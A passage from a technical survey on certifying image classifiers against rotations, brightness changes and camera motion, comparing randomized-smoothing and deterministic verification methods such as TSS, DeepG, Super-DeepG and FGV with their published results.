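The last two rows support this. Certifying robustness to brightness changes requires no pixel noise, and 70.0% of ImageNet photographs receive a certificate. For rotation, the noise alone reduces accuracy on upright pictures to the 46.2% given earlier, so even the tightest proof could not have certified more than that share.

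The combined rows matter in practice because real disturbances are rarely pure rotations. On ImageNet, also allowing a brightness change and a small arbitrary change to the pixels lowers certified accuracy by only about 4 points.

### A learned rotation, and combinations

TSS needs a new mathematical bound for each transformation that is not resolvable. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, avoid this by training a neural network to imitate the transformation. The imitation has a fixed form:

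τ(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x))

F₁ turns the parameter θ into a list of numbers, F₂ does the same for the picture, and H produces the transformed picture from the sum of the two lists. In practice F₁ is linear, meaning it multiplies θ by a fixed matrix A and adds a constant.

Suppose that turning the picture by ξ changed its code F₂ by exactly Aξ. Turning it again by θ would then give the same sum as turning the original by θ + ξ, and rotations would add. Real codes do not behave so neatly. To cover the mismatch, Hao and colleagues add random noise to the sum inside the network, along with the usual noise on the parameter. The certified radius is

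R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / 2M*

M* = the largest value of √(1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂²)

In this formula, σ₁ is the noise on the parameter, σ₂ is the noise inside the network, and D is the size of the mismatch, measured as a rate of change. If D is zero, the formula becomes the ordinary one with σ₁, and the radius shrinks as D grows.

The radius R applies to the imitation. If the imitation never differs from the real transformation by more than ε, the radius for the real one is at least R(1 − Aₑε), where Aₑ is a constant that depends on the imitating network. The guarantee therefore depends on the values used for ε and M*, both upper bounds over many possible inputs. A value that is too low would make the certified radius too large.

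For rotation, the learned version does slightly worse than TSS, certifying 65.6% of CIFAR-10 images at ±10° against 70.6%. Hao and colleagues suggest that TSS's rotation-specific bound is tighter than their general one. But their approach covers more transformations. On CIFAR-10 it also certifies 44.6% of images against zoom blur and 45.3% against pixelation, for which the older methods had no certificates.

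*General Lipschitz*, by Korzh and colleagues, covers combinations of transformations by bounding how fast the vote share can change. The method follows a path through the space of parameters, from no change to, say, a 56-pixel shift with a 20% change in brightness, and adds up the greatest possible loss of votes along the way. If the correct label would still have more than half the votes at the end, it is safe at every earlier point too, so one check at the end certifies the whole path.

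On ImageNet, this method certified 46% of photographs against brightness changes of up to 0.2 combined with shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction, compared with 2% for TSS. Other combinations remain difficult. The method certified 9% against moderate contrast changes combined with shifts of up to 25 pixels, because so much random variation often left the correct label with less than half the votes. It requires resolvable transformations, so it does not apply to rotation, which Korzh and colleagues leave to future work.

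### Whether the 2021 ImageNet result still stands

The 30.4% for rotations of up to 30° on ImageNet dates from 2021, and later methods have mostly had other aims. Hao and colleagues did not test on ImageNet, and Korzh and colleagues do not cover rotation. Alfarra and colleagues report 39% on ImageNet, but only for rotations within ±10°. Like their CIFAR-10 result, this figure applies to images produced by a single rotation of the original.

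GeoRobust, introduced by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, does handle large ImageNet networks. It searches for the combination of rotation, scaling and shift that most damages a network's output. It divides the parameter space into boxes, tests the network at the centre of each, and cuts the most promising boxes into thirds. This takes a few seconds per image for a ResNet-50, and Wang and colleagues used it to compare 18 ImageNet classifiers.

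If the network's output changes continuously, the search will eventually come arbitrarily close to the worst case. But it has to stop at some point, and the lower bound it gives then depends on how steeply the output can change between the tested points. GeoRobust estimates that steepness from the points themselves. The bound could be wrong if the output changes more steeply somewhere between them, so the result is not a certificate in the sense used here. TSS also relies on a limit on steepness, but it computes that limit from the picture's pixels and accounts for the network by voting over noisy copies. Wang and colleagues note that finding the exact limit for a whole network is NP-hard.

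Deterministic methods avoid the second rotation because they describe each pixel of a single rotation of the original image, as Cohen and colleagues do for bilinear interpolation. These methods have improved since 2021. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports a method that settles up to 32% more test cases than earlier ones, but on the small images of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

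None of these later methods certifies more than 30.4% of ImageNet photographs against every rotation of up to 30° when the classifier receives the rotated picture. That 2021 figure still appears to be the best, although a less prominent paper may have exceeded it.

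## Deterministic proofs over a whole interval of angles

Deterministic methods prove that an ordinary network gives an image the same label at every angle in an interval. A vote over random copies certifies only the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it, and carries a small risk of a false certificate. The difficulty of a deterministic proof depends on how the software fills in the pixels of the rotated image.

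### When rotation yields a finite list of pictures

With nearest-neighbour interpolation, each new pixel copies the old pixel closest to the computed point. A very small increase in the angle usually leaves every pixel copying from the same place, so the picture does not change. It changes only at critical angles, where a computed point crosses the midline between two old pixels. A range of angles therefore produces a finite number of pictures, and running the network on all of them shows whether its prediction stays the same over the whole range.

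Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, built a tool called VeriVis on this idea. For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels and rotations of up to 2° either way, they count at most 95,496 critical angles. A rough calculation gives nearly the same number:

1. When the picture turns by a small angle t, in radians, the point for the pixel at (x, y) moves by about |y|t sideways and |x|t up or down. It crosses about (|x| + |y|)t midlines.
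2. The average of |x| + |y| in this picture is 112, and the range of 4° is 0.07 radians. That makes about 7.8 crossings per pixel, or 392,000 for all the pixels.
3. Four pixels that lie a quarter turn apart cross their midlines at the same angles, which leaves about 98,000 different angles.

The number grows with the cube of the picture's width and reaches 225,552 at 299 × 299 pixels. (The paper's introduction attaches the smaller figure to the larger size, but its detailed results agree with the calculation.)

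Checking one picture on VGG-19, a large ImageNet network, took about 12 minutes on a laptop. Across ten test pictures, an average of 25,308 angles, more than a quarter of the list, changed the label. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works for a network of any design. But combining transformations multiplies the number of pictures to check. Adding the 200 brightness settings that Pei and colleagues use would produce 19 million versions of one photograph, which would take about 40 hours to check.

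Bilinear interpolation makes the list of possible rotated images infinite. Each new pixel's brightness is a weighted average of four old pixels, and the weights change continuously with the angle, so the brightness does too.

Checking a fine grid of angles does not guarantee robustness at the angles in between, because the network may react sharply to small differences between neighbouring pictures. *TSS* covers those angles by voting over noisy copies. Deterministic methods compute limits on every pixel over the whole interval, then work out what the network could return for any picture within those limits.

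### DeepG: a line below and a line above each pixel

The simplest limits are a lowest and a highest brightness for each pixel. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, use sloping lines instead, so that the limits move with the angle. Their system, DeepG, finds each line in three steps. As an invented example, take one pixel over angles θ from 0° to 6°, with these sampled values:

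| Angle | 0° | 2° | 4° | 6° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

1. **Fit a line under the samples.** Of all the lines that stay at or below the four values, take the one with the smallest average gap. Here it is 0.30 + 0.06θ. It may still be wrong elsewhere. If the pixel's brightness at 1° is 0.35, the line is too high there, at 0.36.
2. **Bound the rate of change.** Suppose the pixel's brightness can change by at most 0.10 per degree. The line rises by 0.06 per degree, so the gap between pixel and line can change by at most 0.16 per degree.
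3. **Shift the line until it is a sound bound.** Cut the interval into 60 pieces of 0.1° and measure the gap in the middle of each. No angle is more than 0.05° from a middle, so the true gap can be at most 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.008 smaller than the nearest measured one. If the smallest measured gap is −0.012, the gap is never below −0.020. Lowering the line by 0.020 gives 0.28 + 0.06θ, which holds at every angle from 0° to 6°.

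As in *TSS*, checking a grid of angles is enough because the rate of change is limited. To compute this limit from the picture, the program works out how fast the pixel's source point moves and how steeply the brightness changes in each grid square along its path, then uses the largest rate it finds. A coarser grid of angles would also give a sound line, but a looser one. With three pieces of 2°, the line would have to drop by 0.17.

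The same steps with the inequalities reversed give an upper line, for example 0.315 + 0.075θ. The two lines confine the pixel value to a range between 0.035 and 0.125 wide, depending on the angle. A fixed interval would have to run from 0.30 to 0.66, a width of 0.36 at every angle.

In step 3, DeepG repeatedly splits the piece with the worst guaranteed gap, rather than using equal pieces, until the remaining uncertainty is below a chosen tolerance. For rotations of up to 2° combined with size changes of up to 5%, Balunović and colleagues certified 96.5% of images in 1.2 seconds, using 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.01. Using 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001 raised the certified share only to 98.2% and took 46 seconds.

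### Carrying the lines through the network

A neuron in a network adds up its inputs with fixed weights. Suppose a neuron computes p − q, where p is the pixel above and q is a second pixel whose value lies between 0.20 + 0.05θ and 0.24 + 0.05θ. The neuron's lowest possible output is the lower line of p minus the upper line of q, or 0.04 + 0.01θ, and its highest is 0.115 + 0.025θ. Since the lower bound is positive at every angle in the interval, the output is too.

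With fixed intervals, p lies between 0.30 and 0.66 and q between 0.20 and 0.54, so p − q could be anything from −0.24 to 0.46. The intervals allow the darkest p to occur with the brightest q, although one occurs at 0° and the other at 6°. The lines rule this out because they depend on the same θ.

After the sum, most of the networks in this field apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a neuron's value is positive throughout the interval, its lines stay the same. If it is negative throughout, the output is 0. If the value could be on either side of zero, no single line matches ReLU, because its graph bends at zero, so the verifier encloses the graph between two straight lines. For a value between −0.24 and 0.46, the upper line rises from 0 at the left end to 0.46 at the right, and at zero it is too high by 0.16.

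These errors build up from layer to layer. At the last layer, the verifier subtracts the upper bound of each rival label's score from the lower bound of the correct label's score. If the smallest difference is, for example, 0.50 − 0.06θ, it is still 0.14 at 6°, so the image is certified. If any difference could be negative, the image is not certified.

Sloping lines certify far more images than fixed intervals. For rotations of up to 30°, with the same verifier and the same division of the range, DeepG's sloping lines certified 87.8% of the MNIST digits that the network had labelled correctly, and fixed intervals certified 7.1%. For shifts of up to 2 pixels in each direction, the figures were 77% and 0%. On CIFAR-10 at ±10°, DeepG also certified 87.8% (65 of 74 pictures), so the figure that Alfarra and colleagues list for it is correct.

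The network's training matters as much as the bounds. For the same shifts, DeepG certified 12% of digits on an ordinarily trained network and 46.5% on one trained with shifted digits. Adding worst-case pixel noise to the shifted digits during training raised the share to 77%, probably because loose pixel bounds affect the network much as noise does.

### Why cutting the interval helps

All these methods divide the range of angles into pieces and try to prove the classifier robust on each piece separately. The pieces meet at their end points, so the proofs together cover the whole range, and the image is certified only if all of them succeed.

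A short piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so halving the width of a piece reduces the gap between the curve and its line to about a quarter, but only halves the width of a fixed interval. The line has less of an advantage where a pixel's curve has a kink, which can happen when its source point moves from one grid square to the next. Shorter pieces also leave fewer neurons whose inputs could be either positive or negative, which keeps the errors inside the network small. The verifier has to run once for each piece, so a faster method can use more and shorter pieces.

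### Super-DeepG

DeepG is slow because it calls an optimisation program for each pixel and then refines the pieces in step 3 one after another. In April 2026, Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA published Super-DeepG, which replaces both procedures with formulas that a graphics processor (GPU) can evaluate for all pixels at once.

For step 1, they prove that the best lower line touches at least one of the samples. If it touched none, raising it a little would reduce the average gap. The program therefore computes which slopes are possible through each sample in turn. In the invented example, a line through 0.44 at 2° would need a slope of at least 0.07 to stay below the first sample and at most 0.055 to stay below the last, so no such line exists. A line through 0.30 at 0° can have any slope up to 0.06, and 0.06 gives the smallest gap.

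For step 3, Super-DeepG uses a fixed number N of equal pieces and measures all the gaps together:

N ≥ L × w / 2ε

Here L is the limit on how fast the gap can change, w is the width of the interval and ε is the largest acceptable allowance. With L = 0.16, w = 6° and ε = 0.008, N is 60, as above.

Cohen and colleagues ran both systems on the same networks, using 100 test images:

| Images and transformation | Clean accuracy | Certified, DeepG | Certified, Super-DeepG | Time per image, DeepG | Time per image, Super-DeepG |
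|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 98% | 98% | 98% | 211 s | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 74% | 65% | 65% | 2,390 s | 7.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, size ±1% | 79% | 69% | 75% | 248 s | 0.83 s |
| MNIST, shifts of ±1 pixel both ways | 99% | 98% | 98% | 461 s | 1.3 s |

Ten samples per pixel were enough in step 1. On CIFAR-10, using ten samples reduced the time for rotation from 7.6 to 1.9 seconds without losing any certificates.

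The speed-up of up to 526 times is partly due to hardware. DeepG ran on an older processor without a GPU, and the researchers note that it was slower there than in its original publication. Yang and colleagues had measured 78 seconds per image for DeepG on CIFAR-10, also with 65 of 100 images certified. Super-DeepG is about 10 to 40 times as fast as that.

Super-DeepG also produced results on TinyImageNet, a collection of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes that DeepG could not handle. On a network with no special training for rotation, it certified 18 of 100 photographs for rotations of up to 5°, taking 3.7 seconds for each. The network labelled 59 of the 100 correctly when upright. Of these 59, 41 were not certified for rotation, and it is unclear how many of them the network would mislabel at some angle within 5° and how many only lack a proof. Super-DeepG certified 36 photographs for size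 changes of up to 2% and 48 for slants of up to 2%.

### FGV: rougher bounds and a network to match

FGV, the fast verifier by Yang and colleagues, instead bounds each pixel with a fixed interval. These bounds are loose, so FGV compensates by splitting the range of angles into a very large number of very short pieces. The position of each source point and the weights of its neighbours depend on the angle but not on the picture, so the program computes them once and reuses them for the whole test set. It stores only the nonzero weights, which make up less than 1% of the total.

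Fixed intervals widen quickly inside a network, so FGV works well only on networks trained for it. The matching training method, certified geometric training (CGT), does the following at each step:

1. Turn the training picture by a random angle from the range and compute the network's ordinary loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is.
2. Take a narrow interval around that angle, carry its pixel bounds through the network, and form the worst possible set of scores: the lowest for the correct label and the highest for every other.
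3. Compute the loss for these worst-case scores, and adjust the network to reduce a weighted sum of both losses.

Covering the whole range of angles at every training step would take too long. Because the angle is chosen at random, training still reaches all parts of the range over time.

The CIFAR-10 network that gave the 63.2% reported earlier for FGV was trained with CGT and had a clean accuracy of 80.5%, compared with 71.2% for the network used with DeepG. The largest gain was for MNIST digits that change in size (by up to 5%), angle (up to 5°), contrast (up to 5%) and brightness together. FGV with CGT certified 92.6% of them, up from 34% with DeepG.

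FGV does much worse without CGT. Its best result on the CIFAR-10 network in the table above, the 23% mentioned earlier, used pieces 0.00002° wide and took 44 seconds per picture. Pieces a tenth as wide took ten times as long and certified no more. This is surprising, because the slack in fixed intervals should vanish as the pieces shrink. Rounding may be the reason, since a turn of 0.000002° moves the edge of a CIFAR-10 picture by less than a millionth of a pixel, which is about the limit of the single-precision arithmetic these programs commonly use.

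FGV and Super-DeepG perform similarly on the networks trained with CGT. At ±10° on CIFAR-10, both reached the same certified accuracy in about a second, although FGV needed 100,000 pieces per picture and Super-DeepG needed 1,600.

CGT lowers clean accuracy on harder images. On TinyImageNet, its networks labelled only 26% to 36% of upright pictures correctly. The best of them reached a certified accuracy of 17.4% for ±5° over the full test set. Super-DeepG's certified accuracy was almost the same, at 18%, but its network correctly labelled 59% of the 100 upright pictures it was tested on. That sample is too small to show which method's certified accuracy is higher, but the difference in clean accuracy is too large to be chance.

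### Two lines on each side

A single line fits badly when a pixel brightens and then darkens within one piece. Batten and colleagues therefore allow several lines for each bound and use two in their experiments. At each angle, the upper bound is the lower of its two lines, so it can follow the pixel's brightness up to a peak and back down. The lower bound is the higher of its two lines, so it can follow a dip.

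The method divides the interval and fits one line to the samples in each part, while requiring every line to be a valid bound for all the samples. It then shifts the resulting bound as DeepG does. The verifier still runs only once for the whole interval, on a set of pictures that is usually smaller than with single lines and never larger.

The extra line helps most when the interval is wide and the network has several layers. On a convolutional network for MNIST, with no division of the range and a limit of 30 minutes per digit, the certified share of 50 digits rose as follows:

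| Transformation | One line each side | Two lines each side |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 10° | 20% | 48% |
| Slant up to 20% | 18% | 50% |
| Shift | 0% | 32% |
| Change of size | 0% | 10% |

Tighter bounds also cut the average verification time for rotation from 1,447 to 1,044 seconds. For a small two-layer network and rotations of up to 5°, the share rose only from 26% to 28% because the pixel curves were nearly straight.

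A second line also helps much less when the range is split into smaller pieces. For CIFAR-10 images rotated by up to 2° and sheared by up to 2%, with the range split into four pieces, DeepG had certified 54.2% of the correctly labelled images. A more exact verifier certified 65% with single lines and 66% with two. The second line also helps less when a pixel curve has many bends, because two lines that must enclose all the bends end up nearly parallel.

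All four methods can be compared on MNIST rotations of up to 30°. The "standard" network was trained on rotated digits with worst-case noise. Its results cover 100 digits, and the CGT network's cover 10,000.

| Method | Bounds | Network | Pieces | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | one line each side | standard | 60 | 98% | 211 s |
| Super-DeepG | one line each side | standard | 60 | 98% | 0.40 s |
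| Batten and colleagues | two lines each side | standard | 10 | 91% | 28 s |
| FGV | fixed interval | standard | 24,000 | 70% | 2.8 s |
| FGV | fixed interval | CGT | 240 | 94.2% | 0.002 s |
| Super-DeepG | one line each side | CGT | 30 | 94.3% | 0.17 s |

With ten pieces of equal width, the two-line method certified 91 digits and Super-DeepG certified 86. Using narrower pieces increased the number certified by more than adding the second line did, and took less time. This may not hold when each run of the verifier is very slow.

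Durand and colleagues have since rewritten the two-line method. On CIFAR-10, their version reduced the average run time per image from 910 to 99 seconds for rotations of 5°, and from 891 to 531 seconds for rotations of 20°, where the bounds were also about 7% tighter.

### Limits in network size and number of parameters

The verifier accounts for more of the running time as networks get larger. In 2019, Balunović and colleagues tested DeepG on two larger CIFAR-10 networks with rotations of up to 2°. Computing the pixel bounds took about 25 seconds per image on both. The verifier then took 528 seconds on a network of 312,000 neurons and 1,652 seconds on one of 558,000. It certified about 76% of all images on the smaller network but only about 33% on the larger, whose special training had reduced its clean accuracy to 40%.

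Faster pixel bounds do not remove this obstacle. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) report in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that complete verifiers are still too slow for deep networks, and that incomplete ones lose more precision as networks get deeper. Their tool verifies similar images in groups and is 2.3 times as fast on average, but they test it on pixel noise with MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the classification tests described here for rotation with bilinear interpolation, the largest images come from TinyImageNet and have about a twelfth as many pixels as the usual ImageNet input.

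The number of parameters also limits these proofs. Cutting each of d ranges into k pieces makes k^d combinations, and each needs its own proof. For the shifts in the Super-DeepG table, ten pieces in each direction make 100 combinations. The grid in step 3 grows in the same way, from 250 points for a rotation to 62,500 for two parameters and 15.6 million for three. Published tests with several parameters therefore use small ranges. For example, FGV's 42.3% on CIFAR-10 covers rotations of up to 1° and size changes of up to 1%, with slight changes of contrast and brightness.

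### What a proof without votes offers

A deterministic certificate has no failure probability α. Yang and colleagues point out that it holds even against an attacker who adapts to the method, and that the network still labels each new picture in a single run.

The same bounds work for networks that return a number instead of a label. Yang and colleagues tested a network that predicts the steering angle from a photograph of the road, and bounded its output for photographs rotated by up to 2°. With ordinary training, the certified range of steering angles was 180° wide, which covers every possible answer. With CGT, it was 5.4° wide on average, and the network's average error on unrotated photographs fell from 6.1° to 5.4°. Training with dropout, a common technique, gave a lower error of 4.9° but a certified range of 178°.

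## Camera motion over flat scenes

For every pixel, the deterministic proofs for rotation need a formula for the point in the original image that supplies its brightness, and a limit on how fast that point moves as the angle changes. Both also exist when a camera moves in front of a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway. Durand and colleagues, from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, published them in May 2026 for six camera motions. The camera can roll (turn about the axis of the lens), pitch (turn up or down), yaw (turn to the side), or move forwards, sideways or vertically.

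### How the old picture determines the new one

Write the pixel in column u₀ and row v₀ of the first picture as p₀ = (u₀, v₀, 1). The homography is a 3 × 3 matrix H that gives its position in the second picture:

H = K (R − t nᵀ/d) K₀⁻¹

- K₀ and K describe the camera before and after the motion. Each contains the focal length f, measured in pixels, and the centre of the picture, (x_c, y_c). The inverse K₀⁻¹ converts a pixel into the direction of its ray, and K converts a direction back into a pixel. If the camera stays the same, K = K₀.
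- R is the rotation between the two camera orientations.
- t is the change of position, as three distances.
- n is an arrow of length 1 at right angles to the surface, and nᵀ is the same three numbers written as a row.
- d is the distance from the first camera to the surface, with a sign that depends on which way n points.

Multiplying H by p₀ gives three numbers (a, b, c), and the pixel lands in column a/c and row b/c. Dividing by c makes distant things look smaller. For a flat rotation, c is always 1.

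The formula takes four steps to derive:

1. A point at X, measured from the first camera, is at X′ = RX + t when measured from the second.
2. If the point lies on the surface, then nᵀX + d = 0, so −nᵀX/d = 1.
3. Multiplying t by this 1 changes nothing, and it gives X′ = (R − t nᵀ/d) X.
4. K₀⁻¹p₀ gives the direction of X but not its distance. The final division by c removes the unknown distance.

Only step 2 uses flatness. If the camera turns without changing position, t is zero and H is KRK₀⁻¹. This doesn't depend on n or d, so the shape of the scene and its distance don't matter.

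When a camera moves sideways, however, how far each object shifts in the image depends on its distance. Suppose a camera with f = 100 pixels faces a sign 10 m away and moves 0.5 m to the side. The formula shifts the whole picture by 100 × 0.5/10 = 5 pixels. That is right for the sign, but a wall 50 m away should shift by 1 pixel and a post 2 m away by 25. The photograph doesn't contain these distances, so using the formula requires assuming that everything in view lies on one surface.

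### One pixel under yaw

Measure positions from the centre of the picture, with x to the right and y downwards. After the camera has turned to the right by an angle ψ, the new pixel at (x, y) gets its brightness from this point in the old picture:

x₀ = f · (f sin ψ + x cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − x sin ψ)

y₀ = f · y / (f cos ψ − x sin ψ)

For f = 100, ψ = 10° and the pixel at (20, 10), the denominator is 98.48 − 3.47 = 95.01. Then x₀ = 100 × 37.06/95.01 = 39.0 and y₀ = 1,000/95.01 = 10.5, so the pixel takes its brightness from a point 19 pixels further right. For the pixel at (−20, 10), the same calculation gives (−2.3, 9.8), which is less than 18 pixels further right. The picture therefore shifts and stretches unevenly, which cannot happen in a rotation within the image plane.

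The formula for x₀ is easier to read with angles. If the pixel's ray points at an angle φ to the right of the lens axis, then x₀ = f tan(φ + ψ). Here φ is 11.3°, so x₀ is 100 × tan 21.3°, which is again 39.0.

The denominator reaches zero at φ + ψ = 90°, which for this pixel means a yaw of 78.7°, because the ray is then at right angles to the old camera's axis. As the yaw approaches that angle, the source point moves off to infinity and its speed grows without bound, so a proof whose range included the angle would fail. Durand and colleagues found that the critical angles in their tests lay between 72° and 90°, far outside the ranges they wanted to verify. The pixel's brightness stays finite because the software fills in a padding value once the source point leaves the picture.

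### Bounds on a moving pixel

Away from the critical angle, the rest of the proof works as it does for rotation. The program samples the pixel's brightness at several angles, fits two lines on each side, and shifts them until they are sound. This requires a new bound on the source point's speed, which Durand and colleagues derive for each of the six motions. Under yaw, the horizontal speed of our pixel's source point rises from 1.8 to 2.0 pixels per degree between 0° and 10°, so checking the ends of the range finds the maximum.

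The earlier two-line method by Batten and colleagues handles only affine transformations, which keep parallel lines parallel, so speed could be compared only for flat rotation. For rotations of 5° on MNIST, the new program cut the average time per image from 88 to 7 seconds. It starts splitting the range of angles in the first round, which reduced the splitting steps from 124 to about 18, and it processes the pixels in parallel. At 20° the time fell only from 90 to 36 seconds. Its bounds were about 1% tighter at 5° and 6% tighter at 20°.

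Such a program can easily become unsound. The allowance for unsampled angles has to include the slope of the line as well as the pixel's own rate of change (0.06 and 0.10 per degree in the example used for DeepG), but the code had left out the slope. Durand and colleagues added it in a correction in April 2026. They do not report whether this changed any result.

### Digits, objects and traffic signs

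The main tests used networks from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. For each kind of image, Durand and colleagues took 100 test pictures, filled the missing parts with black, and passed the pixel bounds to the verifier VENUS. The traffic signs come from GTSRB, a German collection with 43 classes. This is the share of pictures with a certificate:

| Motion | Range | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
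|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0° to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch | 0° to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw | 0° to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forwards | 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical | 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

The ranges run in one direction only, so a certificate for 0° to 5° covers half as much as one for ±5°.

Roll is much easier than pitch or yaw. Durand and colleagues point out that roll is an ordinary flat rotation, which people commonly include in training. Roll also moves the picture less, which probably matters too. With a smallest critical angle of 72°, the outermost pixels lie about 18° off the camera's axis, so the focal length for a CIFAR-10 picture is about 49 pixels. A yaw of 5° shifts the whole picture by about 4 pixels out of 32, while a roll of 5° leaves the centre in place and moves the middle of each edge by 1.4 pixels.

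The rows for the three moves need more careful reading because the published formulas assume a level camera above a horizontal surface, such as a road. A sideways move then slants the picture, and a vertical move stretches or squeezes it. An upright sign facing the camera would instead shift sideways, or grow as the camera approached. These results therefore appear to treat each digit or sign as if it were painted on the ground. How much a 1 m move changes the picture also depends on the camera's assumed height.

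Computing the bounds took 42 seconds per image on MNIST and 31 minutes on CIFAR-10. For traffic signs it took about 5 minutes, but VENUS then ran for an average of 89 minutes.

### Weak networks or loose bounds

A column of zeros could mean that camera motion makes the traffic-sign network mislabel signs, or only that the proofs fail. VENUS ran out of time on 178 of the 600 tests (six motions on each of 100 pictures). The network's accuracy on upright signs is 81.5%, so if the pictures were typical, it mislabelled about 110 of the 600 before the camera moved. In the remaining 310 or so, VENUS found a mislabelled image within the pixel bounds, but as with other enclosures, that image may be one that no camera could take.

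There is good evidence that the network is weak. Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, describe it along with two others that take larger pictures. All three networks are made for small devices, and nearly all of their weights are +1 or −1. The 2023 competition included 45 tests of whether these networks kept their label when each pixel changed by at most 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness steps out of 255. No program proved that the label stayed the same in any test, and the most successful, α,β-CROWN, found valid counterexamples in 39. Only 36 of the tests allowed more than one step, so in at least three tests a change of one step per pixel was enough to change the label.

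But networks of this kind also make bounds loose, because their neurons output only +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the input. If a neuron's input lies between −0.01 and 0.01, its output could be either value, so the output bounds must be −1 and 1. A ReLU neuron's output would vary by only 0.01. Slightly loose pixel bounds can therefore become very loose after one layer.

Filling the gaps with a reflection of the picture instead of black left the traffic-sign results unchanged, so black borders do not explain the zeros. On CIFAR-10, reflection raised the certified share from 34% to 42% for yaw up to 2.5°, but only from 7% to 9% for yaw up to 5°.

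The results for larger yaw angles on MNIST suggest that the method loses some certificates by treating the whole range at once:

| Yaw from 0° up to | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

Some of this fall must be real, because a yaw of 10° pushes part of a digit out of the frame. But using shorter pieces might reduce it. Super-DeepG certified more MNIST digits for rotation that way, and Durand and colleagues suggest the same remedy for their own method.

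Timeouts matter more on larger networks. For a wider CIFAR-10 network, VENUS certified 6% of pictures under yaw and ran out of time on 50%, so the true share could be from 6% to 56%. Durand and colleagues chose VENUS because it could handle two lines per bound and still be complete, but faster programs exist. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools again ran on GPUs and combined linear bounds with repeated splitting of the problem. VENUS was not among the 13 entrants. The competition's new file format can express linear relations between inputs, which the old one could not, so it may become easier to give two-line bounds to the faster programs.

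A test that takes little compute would distinguish weak networks from loose bounds much better. The tester would turn the camera in steps of 0.1°, run the network on each picture, and count the signs whose label changes. Each change would be a confirmed failure. Durand and colleagues report no such count, so the zeros show that nobody has a proof of robustness for these signs, but not that a 5° turn fools the network on every one.

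### A runway classifier

The case closest to practical use is a network that classifies whether a runway is visible in a picture taken from a landing aircraft. The pilot could use the result when deciding whether to land or go around. Durand and colleagues trained a small network on LARD, a public collection of runway pictures, after shrinking the pictures to 32 × 32 pixels to make verification feasible. They counted a runway as visible if it covered more than 25 pixels and as absent if it covered less than one, and excluded the pictures in between. The network classified 594 of the 656 test pictures correctly. It missed 26 of the 187 visible runways.

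The verification used only pictures that the network had labelled correctly. Of these, 16% received a certificate for moves of 10 cm and 1% for turns of 1°.

Moving the camera 10 cm to the side should hardly affect an aerial picture. From a height of 100 m, it shifts the bottom row of such a picture by less than 0.02 pixels. Durand and colleagues do not state the height they used, so it is hard to tell how demanding the test was. A 1° turn shifts the picture more, by nearly a whole pixel if the field of view was similar to that in the other tests.

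Training included rotated, shifted and distorted images, with rotations of up to 10°, but the network's robustness was still not provable at 1°. This agrees with the DeepG results, where training on shifted digits helped but adding worst-case pixel noise helped much more. Durand and colleagues did not train with such noise and leave it to future work.

Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, found confirmed failures in a related landing system. In this system, a network locates the four corners of the runway and a program calculates the aircraft's position from them. Theau and Ducoffe used GeoRobust to search for the roll angle that caused the largest error, and counted an error above 1,000 m as a failure. If the network missed the runway, they set the error at 5,000 m. On approaches closer than 2,600 m, a roll of about 15°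 in either direction was enough to make the system fail on more than 90% of pictures. Further away, it took about 30°.

In their tests, an attack that followed the gradient, the usual method for pixel noise, found fewer failures than trying angles at random. With roll limited to 10° and moderate changes of contrast, the median error it found levelled off at around 500 m, while GeoRobust's passed 1,000 m within two seconds. Running only the gradient attack would have made the system seem much safer than it was. Theau and Ducoffe suggest using GeoRobust to narrow down the dangerous angles and then applying a formal verifier to those.

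### Parallax, occlusion and light

A homography rearranges the brightness values of one photograph, so it leaves out parallax, as in the example of the post and the wall, and occlusion, which occurs when a lamp post slides in front of the sign as the car moves. It also leaves out changes of light. A real sign may reflect the sun from one camera position and not from another, but the formula gives each point on the sign the same brightness from every position.

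One way to allow for depth is to treat the picture as several flat layers that move separately. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, do this for networks that steer simple simulated machines from pictures. One machine is an arm with two links. The picture of the first link turns about a fixed point, while that of the second turns by its own angle and also follows the end of the first. Each link has a mask α, which is 1 where the link covers a pixel, 0 where it doesn't, and in between at its border. The program uses DeepG to bound the brightness and the mask of each link, and then combines the layers:

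pixel = α × link + (1 − α) × background

If the link's brightness is 0.9, the background's is 0.1 and α lies between 0.2 and 0.4, the pixel lies between 0.26 and 0.42. For pictures of 100 × 100 pixels, the calculation took between 4 and 26 seconds per time step, depending on the machine. The resulting limits on the machine's future position widened over time but stayed useful for several steps.

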